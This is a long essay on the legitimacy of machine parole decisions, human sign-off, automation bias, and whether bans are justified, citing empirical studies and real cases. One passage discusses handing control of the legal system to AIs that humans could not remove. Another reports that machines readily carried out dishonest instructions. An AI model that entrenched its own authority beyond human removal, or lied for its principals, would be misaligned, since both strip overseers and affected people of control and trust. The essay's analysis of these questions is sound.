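California has since decided that consent isn't enough. A law that its governor signed on September 30, 2026 forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, with no exception for parties who agree to it (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) had concluded from an earlier draft that the association's tool would be unusable in California arbitrations. Under the final wording, that probably depends on whether drafting an award for someone else to revise counts as part of the decision-making process. Two California builders can still choose a retired plumber to arbitrate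 their dispute, but they can't agree to let the plumber delegate the decision to a language model.

This looks paternalistic when the parties are companies with lawyers, but more reasonable if the tool spreads. The association expects to extend it eventually to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. In those fields the company usually writes the arbitration clause, and a new employee signs it with her other first-day paperwork. If she objects, her alternative is to look for another job. American courts often enforce such clauses, but her signature is little evidence that she accepts a machine's judgment.

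Consent also covers only what people agreed to. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI. People who choose an arbitrator for her experience have authorised her to decide, and she can't pass that authority to a program without their consent.

None of this transfers easily to parole. A prisoner could sign a form accepting the machine's decision, but her agreement would be with the state that is imprisoning her, so her consent may not be free. The people who might become victims if the machine releases the wrong prisoner haven't agreed to anything. Parole needs authority that binds people who never agreed, and only a public procedure, such as a statute, can provide it.

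### Authority that nobody can take back

Thomas Hobbes thought that people who set up a sovereign authorise everything the sovereign does and can't later withdraw that authority. John Locke thought that rulers hold their power in trust, and that it returns to the people if the rulers betray them. Modern democracies follow Locke, and regular elections are supposed to let the people take power back peacefully.

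Authority doesn't always have to be revocable. Under California law, a written agreement to arbitrate is generally irrevocable. This makes sense, because otherwise the losing side would withdraw. But such an agreement covers disputes under a particular contract, and people can keep track of what they have given up, whereas a statute that hands all future parole hearings to a machine covers prisoners who haven't been born yet.

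The legislature could repeal the statute, but it might not be able to do without the machine. Suppose it dismissed the board years ago, and recruiting and training a new one would take 18 months, during which 15,000 hearings would come due. Legislators who had lost confidence in the machine would have to let it decide those cases or leave the prisoners without a hearing. Many would probably vote to keep it for another year because they had no alternative, so the vote would be little evidence that they still approved of it.

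One way to let the public change its mind later is to keep a small human board. Suppose officials send it one hearing in ten, chosen at random. The board would decide 1,000 cases a year and get 100 wrong, where the machine would have got 70 wrong. That is 30 extra mistakes a year, compared with 300 if the board heard every case. Officials could also keep comparing the board and the machine on similar cases. I doubt that this would console the 30 people, but prisoners as a group also benefit if the state can withdraw a machine that has started to fail.

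The problem is much harder for the general handoff of power that Bentham's Bulldog favors. He says it would eventually mean giving AIs control over the legal system. Whoever controls the legal system also controls the procedure for taking power back, so humans could reverse the decision only if the AIs let them. He insists the AIs' values must stay open to revision, but he does not require that humans keep the power to dismiss the AIs. Future generations would live under an authority that their ancestors approved but that they could not remove, and on Locke's view it would be hard to call that authority theirs.

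### Whom the present system leaves out

Bentham's Bulldog replies to the complaint that handing decisions to machines would disenfranchise humans. He says that on several plausible views, the quality of decisions matters more than who takes part in making them. He argues that people already elect representatives instead of voting on everything, they don't let children vote, and nobody thinks a democracy must consult people who know nothing about cancer before choosing which treatments to develop. He adds that most voters know little about what they vote on, so perhaps their participation is valuable only for its results.

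Each of these comparisons leaves out an important difference. Voters can remove their representatives. Children grow up and get the vote. Cancer researchers don't give orders to anyone, and patients can refuse the treatments they develop. If AIs ruled permanently, humans would be like children who never come of age. An instrumentalist like Arneson could consistently accept this if the results were good enough, but the examples give people who aren't already instrumentalists little reason to agree.

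His other main reply is that keeping humans in charge also disenfranchises digital beings. He expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital, and cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that they could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one. If they are moral patients, a society that denied them any political voice would exclude almost everyone it governed. Giving them ordinary political rights would hand them control, since they would win every vote.

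This is the more interesting reply because it appeals to equal standing rather than superior wisdom, so a proceduralist can accept it. But it has practical difficulties that human suffrage never had. A company with enough servers could copy a loyal voter a million times before an election, so someone would have to decide which copies count, and that decision would determine who governs. The reply also supports rule by digital minds only as members of the community with interests of their own. No one has good reason to think that any machine excluded by keeping the parole board wants a vote, so the reply doesn't count against keeping it.

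He also suggests a compromise in which humans would control the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Taken literally, this would keep every prison on Earth under human control.

His general point that the default is also open to objection applies to parole, though in a way he doesn't mention. In the United States, only Maine, Vermont and the District of Columbia let everyone in prison vote. Elsewhere, the people a parole board judges currently have no say in who appoints the board or what rules it follows. If authority must come from the people who are under it, most American parole boards already lack it. If it is enough that the political community as a whole grants it, and that prisoners used to belong to the electorate and may rejoin it, the same community could grant it to a machine. Either way, the condition doesn't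 seem to favor the board over a machine that a legislature has openly adopted, that outsiders can check and that the state can still do without. It does count against a machine that the ministry installed on its own initiative.

### What people say they would accept

If authority depends on what the public could agree to, it seems natural to ask the public. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray did so in nine studies published in 2018, and most later research starts from their results. Participants disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when they read that a decision had turned out well. This aversion was associated with a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce it by limiting the machine to advice, by describing it as more capable of experience, and by describing it as more expert. Some of these changes helped,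 but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which Americans rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. They rated the human judge as fairer, a difference the paper calls the human-AI fairness gap. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when people could understand its decision. An AI judge that offered both was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

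A human judge who offered both would presumably still be better, so the comparison matters most where human decision-makers are too busy to offer either. Some parole boards, for example, decide from the file without meeting the prisoner. A machine could hear every prisoner for as long as she wanted to talk.

The human judge's advantage came mainly from a belief that a human would be more accurate and consider the case more thoroughly, and less from doubts about whether an AI judge could understand a party's perspective. Philosophers who object to machine judges tend to emphasise understanding over accuracy and thoroughness. If the public's objection is mostly about accuracy, it may fade as people hear about experiments in which models follow the law more reliably than judges do.

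More recent work suggests that people's acceptance of a machine depends heavily on how its job is described. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) examines AIs whose job is to enforce moral rules that someone else has already made. In one of its five studies, 259 people read about a shoe company that had appointed either an AI system or an executive to check that its factories treated workers ethically. Those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the shoes, averaging 4.88 on a seven-point scale, against 4.53 for those who read about the executive. In a similar study about a bank, the gap was about one point, and participants were much less suspicious that the AI had ulterior motives.

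The comparison favored the AI because participants also read that the company paid its executives according to profits, which gave them a reason to overlook bad conditions at a cheap factory. Parole board members don't earn more by keeping people in prison, so the machine would have less of an advantage over them. Willingness to buy shoes is also an indirect measure of whether someone has a right to decide.

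In their last study, Nyilasy and colleagues asked more directly whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes in a clothing company. The 302 American participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 was the strongest preference for the AI. The average was 46.89 when the job was to apply existing standards, and 34.47 when it was to work out what the standards should be. On average, participants therefore preferred the human for both jobs, though only slightly for applying existing standards. The answers varied widely, with many people holding strong views in each direction.

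People's preferences in this study resemble Moor's proposal to reserve basic values for humans, but parole decisions don't divide neatly into setting values and applying them. A ministry could probably raise approval of its machine just by describing the machine's job as "applying the parole criteria".

People's approval of a machine's decision may depend on whether they are told that humans programmed it. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) describes a study in which 1,002 American adults considered a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. Some read about a repairman at the switch and others about a robot, and in both groups 71.1% thought it permissible to divert the train. When the description added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the figure fell to 61.8%. When participants judged the engineers for programming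 it that way, the figure was 62.9%.

The robot's action was the same in both cases. People seem to hold a decision to a stricter standard when they remember that somebody made it in advance, with time to think. Every parole machine has engineers and a ministry behind it, so the lower figure better reflects what people think of the real arrangement. But a survey that asks only about "an AI" will tend to produce the higher figure.

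People also appear to assume that an intelligent machine is a moral one. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine preregistered studies to test whether descriptions of intelligence affect judgments of morality. In one, 739 British participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, and some then learned that a breakthrough had made the agent vastly more intelligent. Their ratings of the agent's morality rose, by 0.89 points more for the AI than for Tom on a seven-point scale. Greater intelligence also increased participants' trust in the AI, but not in Tom.

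More capable models currently tend to agree better with human moral judgments, so it isn't absurd to infer good moral judgment from intelligence. But Myers and Everett attribute this agreement largely to developers training the models to behave well. A developer could skip that training and still have a very intelligent model. Public trust would probably rise anyway as the news reported more AI proofs of famous theorems, even though such proofs are no evidence of how a model treats prisoners.

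Acceptance data can help a ministry predict whether people will cooperate with a decision or fight it, and they reveal which objections people have. On Estlund's theory, someone then has to argue about whether those objections are reasonable, since his test concerns what qualified people could accept rather than what a sample did accept. A high approval rating that depends on leaving out the engineers, or on confusing intelligence with decency, would not pass that test, and disapproval based on a false belief about accuracy would not be a good objection.

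Answering a survey also doesn't authorise anyone to decide. A participant who moves a slider towards "AI" hasn't agreed to obey it, just as someone who tells a pollster she likes a candidate hasn't voted for him. Most participants were also judging as outsiders, either shoppers or spectators. Researchers could ask the same questions of people in prison, who have more reason to think carefully about the answers, but would still have to separate what prisoners think is legitimate from what they think will get them out.

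## Whether a human signature makes the decision human

A system is still autonomous if an official signs its orders without judging the cases. Governments' most common remedy is to keep a person as the official decider, which avoids asking anyone to authorize a machine. In the parole case, the machine would recommend release or refusal and a board member would sign the order. This seems to answer several objections, since the board member can feel remorse, suffer punishment and understand what prison means.

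### How advice turns into a decision

The change can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose that once the machine is working, the ministry cuts the board from ten members to two to save money. Each member then signs 5,000 orders a year, or about 23 every working day, which leaves 21 minutes for each prisoner. That is enough time to read the machine's summary and look through the file, but hardly enough for a hearing.

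A member only has to sign to agree with the machine, but to disagree she must write an explanation and get a supervisor's approval, which might take an hour. If she disagrees three times in one day, she has about 13 minutes left for each file. Following the machine's advice also protects her from blame.

After a few years, the board member is out of practice, perhaps like the Polish doctors who found fewer growths when working without AI after their clinics had introduced it. Her newest colleague has never decided a case unaided, although the board is still the legal decision-maker.

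Reviewing an accurate machine is also hard, because a reviewer can easily add more mistakes than she corrects. The parole machine's 10,000 recommendations include 700 wrong ones and 9,300 right ones. If a reviewer reverses 40% of the wrong ones, she corrects 280 mistakes. But if she also reverses 5% of the right ones, she adds 465, and the total number of mistakes rises from 700 to 885. To reduce the total, she must be more than 13 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the machine's error rate fell to 1%, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

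### What people do with wrong advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches protects people from a system's mistakes.

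One reason is *automation bias*, people's tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for themselves. They overlook problems the system didn't flag and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, London police officers reviewing matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces the bias somewhat but does not eliminate it. Explaining the system's recommendations may not help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the system worked.

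American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from the recommendations of risk assessment tools, according to Green. But they often do so to detain people the tool would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. These judges are plainly making their own decisions, but their signatures don't provide the protection that lawmakers intended.

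Green's evidence is mostly about older tools, many of which produced only a score or a match. Experiments with newer kinds of AI advice have found similar deference. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between job candidates, with and without advice from a simulated AI. Participants working alone or with an unbiased AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time.

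Expertise doesn't seem to be enough protection against wrong AI advice. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received ChatGPT advice with errors planted in three of the six cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was about 73%. The other half received advice without planted errors and scored about 85%.

In a 2026 paper, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not eliminate the pattern, and parole officials would get much less feedback.

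These participants were not deciding about real prisoners, and an official might take more care. But the experiments contained far more wrong advice than a good parole machine would give, and someone who sees a mistake in half her cases has more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one in every 14.

### Control before the signature

People can also control a system through its design. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the *tracing* condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

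A system can meet both conditions without anyone signing its decisions. One example would be a prison computer that orders each prisoner's release on the day her sentence ends. It responds to the reason behind the law, that the state may not hold anyone longer than the court ordered, and to facts such as days credited for good behavior. The official in charge understands the calculation and knows that she must answer for mistakes.

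Suppose a board member signs every order from the parole machine that marks prisoners down for spelling mistakes. The machine fails the tracking condition because the legislature had no reason to care about spelling. It also fails the tracing condition if the member has no idea how the machine scores prisoners' letters and the engineers have never thought about what parole is for. In that case, the signature identifies a person who lacks the understanding that the condition requires.

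The release computer easily meets the tracking condition because it applies a fixed rule. For a discretionary decision, someone would have to show that the machine responds to remorse as the legislature intended, which is much harder. The condition also leaves open whose reasons are relevant. A minister who wants fewer releases before an election and a legislature that wants every prisoner considered individually may both be involved in deploying the same machine.

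People who control a machine by setting its goals may also accept things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using tasks in which people could gain by cheating. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, they could get it to lie without telling it to, by setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Only 12% to 16% were honest in that case, compared with about 95% when they reported the rolls themselves.

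The result does not hold for every kind of delegation. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not always request more cheating from machines than from human agents. But the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

A minister might hesitate to tell a parole board to refuse everyone from a certain district, yet be happy to tell a machine to minimize reoffending without asking how. If the machine then refused everyone from that district, a board member who had to sign its decisions might notice and object. That is a good reason to require her signature, but only if she sees enough of the cases to notice the pattern.

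### A risk score and a drafted ruling

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion and a written list of concerns about the tool accompanied the scores. Eric Loomis, who had received a six-year prison sentence, had challenged the use of his score, partly because the company that made the tool kept its method secret. The court upheld his sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

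Green points out that courts have no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and that if the score may change one, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough. The same problem applies to every human signature on a recommendation. A recommendation is useful only when it leads someone to decide differently or faster than she would have alone, and in those cases it is least clear that the decision is hers.

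Whether the decision is the official's own depends on how the machine's recommendation changed her mind. If the machine flags a medical report on page 212 that she had missed, she can read it and judge what it means. If it only labels the prisoner "high risk", it gives her nothing about the prisoner that she can judge for herself.

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing. Under a new process the state is testing, a Google-run system then reviews the evidence, checks Nevada law and drafts a ruling for the referee to sign. These appeals can involve moral judgments, such as whether a worker's behavior was bad enough to count as misconduct.

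According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials said the system could produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person takes 10 minutes to several hours. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. The simplest cases would therefore take longer than before, and most of the savings would come from the complicated ones. A critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* thought the state would save the time it wanted only "if the review is very cursory".

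That may be too pessimistic, because the referee has already heard the witnesses. Fifteen minutes may be plenty if she knows how she wants to rule and mostly needs help writing it up, but if she waits for the draft before deciding who should win, it is very little time for a file that used to take three hours.

The contract required the system to make decisions that state workers judged correct at least 90% of the time. During testing, the system sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents, although the department's director said both problems had been fixed. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 drafts would include 100 wrong ones, and if referees caught half of them, 50 people would still receive a wrong ruling signed by a human.

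*Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reported that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75%. But in March 2026 the department was still preparing to introduce it. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, later said that the tool was in use and that people could not opt out.

### The strike on the school in Minab

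On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US airstrike hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that helps personnel choose and plan strikes. People disagree about whether Maven contributed to the mistake.

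Early reports blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials thought the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and others who said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. But according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database.

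In October, Bloomberg reported that the software had played a larger role. According to EconoTimes's summary of that report, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target. Bloomberg's sources said that some personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars, and specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site.

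Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time, but nobody has established publicly whether Claude had any role in this strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, Newsweek reported.

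None of these accounts describes software ordering the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but we can't infer much from that about what the person did before deciding. Anyone who checked the recommendation only against the military's records would have found that the two matched, because the records were wrong too. A recent satellite image or an internet search might have revealed the school.

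The strike is therefore weak evidence that AI makes worse decisions than people, since an outdated database could have misled a careful officer working without AI. It is better evidence that human approval protects people only if the person approving checks information other than the data behind the recommendation. Approval offers even less protection if the software also shortens the time for that check.

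### The moral crumple zone

A signature also determines who gets the blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organizations behind it.

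Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies that made the technology blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer, who could have investigated more carefully but hadn't chosen the system.

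Operators are often partly at fault, which makes it easier to overlook everyone else who is. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

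This is almost the opposite of a responsibility gap, because someone does answer for the harm, but it is the wrong person or only one of the right ones. A parole official who signs 23 orders a day is in a similar position if the ministry chose the machine, the number of cases and the penalty for disagreeing. Unlike an officeholder who volunteers in advance to answer for a machine, she may have had no say in how it works and no realistic way to refuse. The ministry can praise the machine when reoffending falls and discipline her when a released prisoner kills someone.

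### Designs that make the reviewer useful

Green considers it an open question how much oversight could improve. Some of the evidence is encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of possible child neglect and abuse to help staff decide which families to investigate. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a software fault had produced wrong scores. They found that staff, who could compare the scores with other information about the families, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than correct ones.

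A second reader can help too. In a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists used an AI system that sent most scans to one reader and the riskiest to two. They found 29% more cancers than under the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every scan, and had 44% less reading to do. Doctors can confirm a cancer with a biopsy, but no such test exists for a wrong parole decision.

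Officials could also write down their decision and reasons before seeing the machine's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a ministry that asked its staff which version they preferred might well reject the most effective ones.

Combining these two ideas could make parole decisions much more accurate. Suppose a board member decides each case first, the machine decides it separately, and a second member settles any disagreement without knowing which decision was the machine's. If the first member is wrong in 10% of cases, the machine is wrong in 7%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 70 cases out of 10,000. They will disagree in 1,560. If the second member gets 10% of those wrong, the process will produce 226 mistakes in total,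 compared with 700 for the machine alone.

The real figure would be higher, because everyone is more likely to get difficult cases wrong. If the second member got 40% of the disputed cases wrong, the total would be 694 errors, almost the same as for the machine alone. Even then, a person would have considered every prisoner's case without reducing accuracy, but the ministry would need its whole board and some extra members.

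Auditors could check that members are really reviewing the cases by planting recommendations known to be wrong, as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. The ministry would have to use only clear cases and intercept the planted recommendations before they took effect. Counting how often members overrule the machine would be a poor test, because a perfect reviewer would agree with the parole machine 93% of the time. Some guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is effectively automated, which could lead officials to disagree just to look independent.

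### What the signer has to do

A signature amounts to a decision if the person who signed could defend the result without citing the machine's recommendation. She would need to have examined the evidence, formed a view about the individual prisoner, and reached reasons of her own that she could give at an appeal. The machine may have changed her mind, provided it did so by showing her something she could assess.

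She also needs enough time, and the power to refuse without facing much worse consequences than she would for agreeing. Both depend on her employer, so the ministry should have to show that it provides them and that its officials catch planted errors. If it can't afford this, it should admit that the machine is deciding and justify letting it do so.

In Nevada, a referee has decided the appeal if she notes down her ruling after the hearing and then uses the AI draft to write it up, but not if she learns the outcome from the draft and finds nothing obviously wrong with it. The two rulings may be identical, so the paperwork won't show which she did.

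## Whether a ban follows from the objections

A legislature that distrusts human sign-off on a machine's parole decisions could ban the machine from making them. But showing that the machine's decisions are illegitimate doesn't establish that a ban is the right response. American courts have sometimes let an official's past acts stand after finding her appointment invalid, because undoing them would have hurt people who had relied on them. Legislators can also fix a defect in authority or compensate the people it affects.

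The claim that machine decisions are illegitimate supports a ban more directly when the state makes them than when a private company does. If the state has no right to keep someone in prison on a machine's decision, a regulator can't create that right by auditing the machine. Supporters of a ban can also argue that a prohibition is easier to enforce than a duty to exercise real judgment. But a ministry could get around a ban on machine decisions by paying someone to sign them. A ban would be easy to enforce only if it also covered machine advice, and that version would sacrifice the most accuracy.

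### How strict and how lasting a ban would be

Some opponents of machine decisions think no benefit could justify allowing them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Galliott and Forge quote, says that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". Taken literally, this is an absolute constraint that would hold however many lives the machines saved. Purves and colleagues, by contrast, treat a machine's lack of moral motives as a strong reason against letting it decide, but one that enough benefit can override.

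Most people accept some absolute or nearly absolute constraints. For example, a judge may not convict an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill several people. That constraint protects one person from being sacrificed for others. A ban on the parole machine is harder to defend in this way. If every prisoner faces a 10% risk of a wrong decision from the board and a 7% risk from the machine, the ban raises the risk for everyone it is supposed to protect. The averages may hide a group that the machine treats worse than the board does, and a ban would protect that group. But this objection concerns how the machine distributes its mistakes, and it would no longer apply if developers corrected the machine.

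How long a ban should last is a separate question from how strict it should be. Someone could think that no benefit justifies judgment by a machine that doesn't understand morality, and still accept machine judges once they do understand it. Someone else could think the objection will always apply, but a large enough gain in accuracy would outweigh it.

How long the ban lasts depends on which condition machines fail. If they lack only authorization, a legislature can end the ban with a vote. If they lack the capacity for moral judgment, the ban lasts until somebody builds a machine that has it, which may never happen. People who want a ban "even if the technology works" therefore need to say what they mean by "works", because a machine could be perfectly accurate without that capacity, or have it and still make more mistakes than the board.

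### Who has to make the case

If nobody can settle these questions, whether a ban follows depends largely on who has the burden of proof. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) places it on the people who want to build machines that reason morally without human input. The paper reviews the reasons researchers have given for building such machines and finds none good enough.

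Some researchers think moral machines are inevitable because robots will work in hospitals and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a therapy dog can work in a care home without reasoning about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do. Even if moral machines were inevitable, that would be a weak reason not to ban them. Countries agreed to ban anti-personnel mines when armies already had them, and have since got rid of 46 million, according to The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*.

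Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Other researchers hope these skills would stop robots from hurting people, but a sensor is enough to keep an elevator door from closing on someone, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins think developers who want safe machines should call them safe rather than moral. They also say nobody could confirm that machines reason better than people without a standard of moral truth to measure the machines against.

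Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that safety is not enough when a machine has to choose between people, as a robotic triage nurse may have to when there isn't enough medicine for everyone who needs it. Safety can also conflict with other values, such as when a patient refuses her medication. And a robot designed only to avoid causing harm wouldn't try to rescue someone who falls into a river. Formosa and Ryan don't want every machine to have moral reasoning, and would decide case by case which ones need it. But they think it would be "morally perverse" to refuse to create better moral decision-makers just so that people can keep making worse choices.

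Formosa and Ryan's most convincing example is a self-driving car that is about to crash, when there is no time to ask a person. Parole boards do have time, and Formosa and Ryan often prefer machines as advisers for decisions that aren't urgent. Supporters of a parole machine therefore have to argue that it decides better than a parole board, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins think nobody can check. Researchers can partly check this with clear cases and tests for unstable verdicts, but not well enough to know how often the machine makes moral errors.

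It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on someone who sells a new product, just as drug companies have to show that a drug works before they may sell it. But the existing parole board also does harm, and it never had to prove that it should decide. If the ministry's figures are right, the machine's supporters have met their burden on accuracy, and the board's defenders have to justify 300 extra mistakes a year.

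A moratorium on sales would also be paternalistic if it stopped informed adults from buying a machine they wanted. Someone might want a household robot that refuses to bring her a fourth glass of wine, and a rule against misleading advertisements would protect her without taking away that choice. The paternalism objection is weak in the parole case, because the ministry buys the machine and the prisoner is subject to its decisions.

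### Huq's objections to a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq asks those who want to keep human deciders to justify it. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which had a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and returned the decisions to people, who found defective pipes far less often. Huq considers several possible grounds for a right to a human decision and thinks none supports a general right.

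Huq starts with accuracy. American law promises people a process with an acceptable rate of error, not a correct decision, and machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. Mistakes by either machines or human officials may fall more heavily on one race, but Huq thinks it is easier to correct a bias centrally in a machine than in many separate officials.

Another possible ground is that people want to take part in decisions about themselves. Huq doubts that this requires a human decider. Criminal defendants mostly take part through lawyers, and it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine one's failings and quickly pass judgment. He finds participation more important when it could change the result. For example, Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and no one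 discovered the mistake until a conscientious official looked into it.

Huq replies that people whom the system has correctly refused would also ask for human review. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and officials can't easily tell these people from those refused by mistake, like Catherine. He would rather correct the data and test the whole system. That could help many future applicants, but Catherine would still need somewhere to live while she waited. Checking whether an official has confused two people is also fairly easy, so a legislature could guarantee human review of factual mistakes without reopening every decision.

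Huq also considers the state's duty to give reasons and to treat people as individuals. Governments often act without giving reasons, as the US Supreme Court does when it declines to hear a case. Designers also build many of their reasons into a machine before anyone uses it. Human predictions, like a machine's, rely on generalizations. But Huq sees a possible problem with using statistics to blame someone for a past act. Suppose 90% of the prisoners on one wing took part in a riot. If the prison punished everyone there because of that figure, a prisoner would have no reason to stay out of the next riot. A parole machine could use statistics to predict reoffending, but it shouldn't infer from them that a particular prisoner rioted.

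Finally, human decisions may benefit society as a whole. Requiring them can lead a government to use lethal drones less often, and it leaves room for the law to develop. Huq thinks these are reasons to keep people in particular roles, not to give everyone a right to a human decision. He tentatively proposes a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision* instead. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He leaves it to later work to say exactly what due process, privacy and equality would require of it.

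Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, defends Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He thinks people should want the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, and may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. He notes that eBay customers who use its automated tool for settling disputes are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. This suggests that people can be happy with an automated decision, but eBay customers, unlike prisoners, can take their business elsewhere.

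Neither Huq nor Coglianese fully supports the parole machine. Huq says that machines are not suitable for decisions with an ethical component, now or in the foreseeable future, and Coglianese concedes that people may be better at fundamental value choices. Huq describes parole as a prediction, but by his reasoning, a machine could estimate the risk and a person would decide how much risk is acceptable. But he wrote before modern language models, and his objection was to what machines can do, so it could stop applying as they improve.

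It would also be hard to tell whether a moral judgment was well calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Parole officials could check a machine's predictions about the people they release in a similar way, but not how much weight it gives to remorse.

A deeper disagreement is about legitimacy. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, calls accuracy, transparency and accountability "easy" problems, because people can at least imagine solutions to them. The "hard" problem is whether law that AI systems make or substantially shape can be legitimate in the way human law is. Huq mostly discusses problems of the easy kind. He says in a footnote that he has no full theory of the state's legitimacy, so he can't completely answer someone who thinks it depends on personal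 participation. His arguments show that several familiar legal interests don't require a human decider, but they leave open whether legitimacy requires one.

### What a ban would cost

In the parole case, a full ban leads to 300 extra wrong decisions a year, or one for every 33 hearings. If the law instead let the board consult the machine, and this lowered the board's error rate from 10% to 8%, a ban on machine decisions alone would lead to 100 extra wrong decisions a year, or one for every 100 hearings.

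A full ban is justified only if having a human decide is worth at least 3% of the harm that a wrong decision does. For a partial ban, the threshold is 1%. If a wrong decision takes away a year of someone's freedom, these thresholds equal 11 days per prisoner for a full ban and just under four for a partial one.

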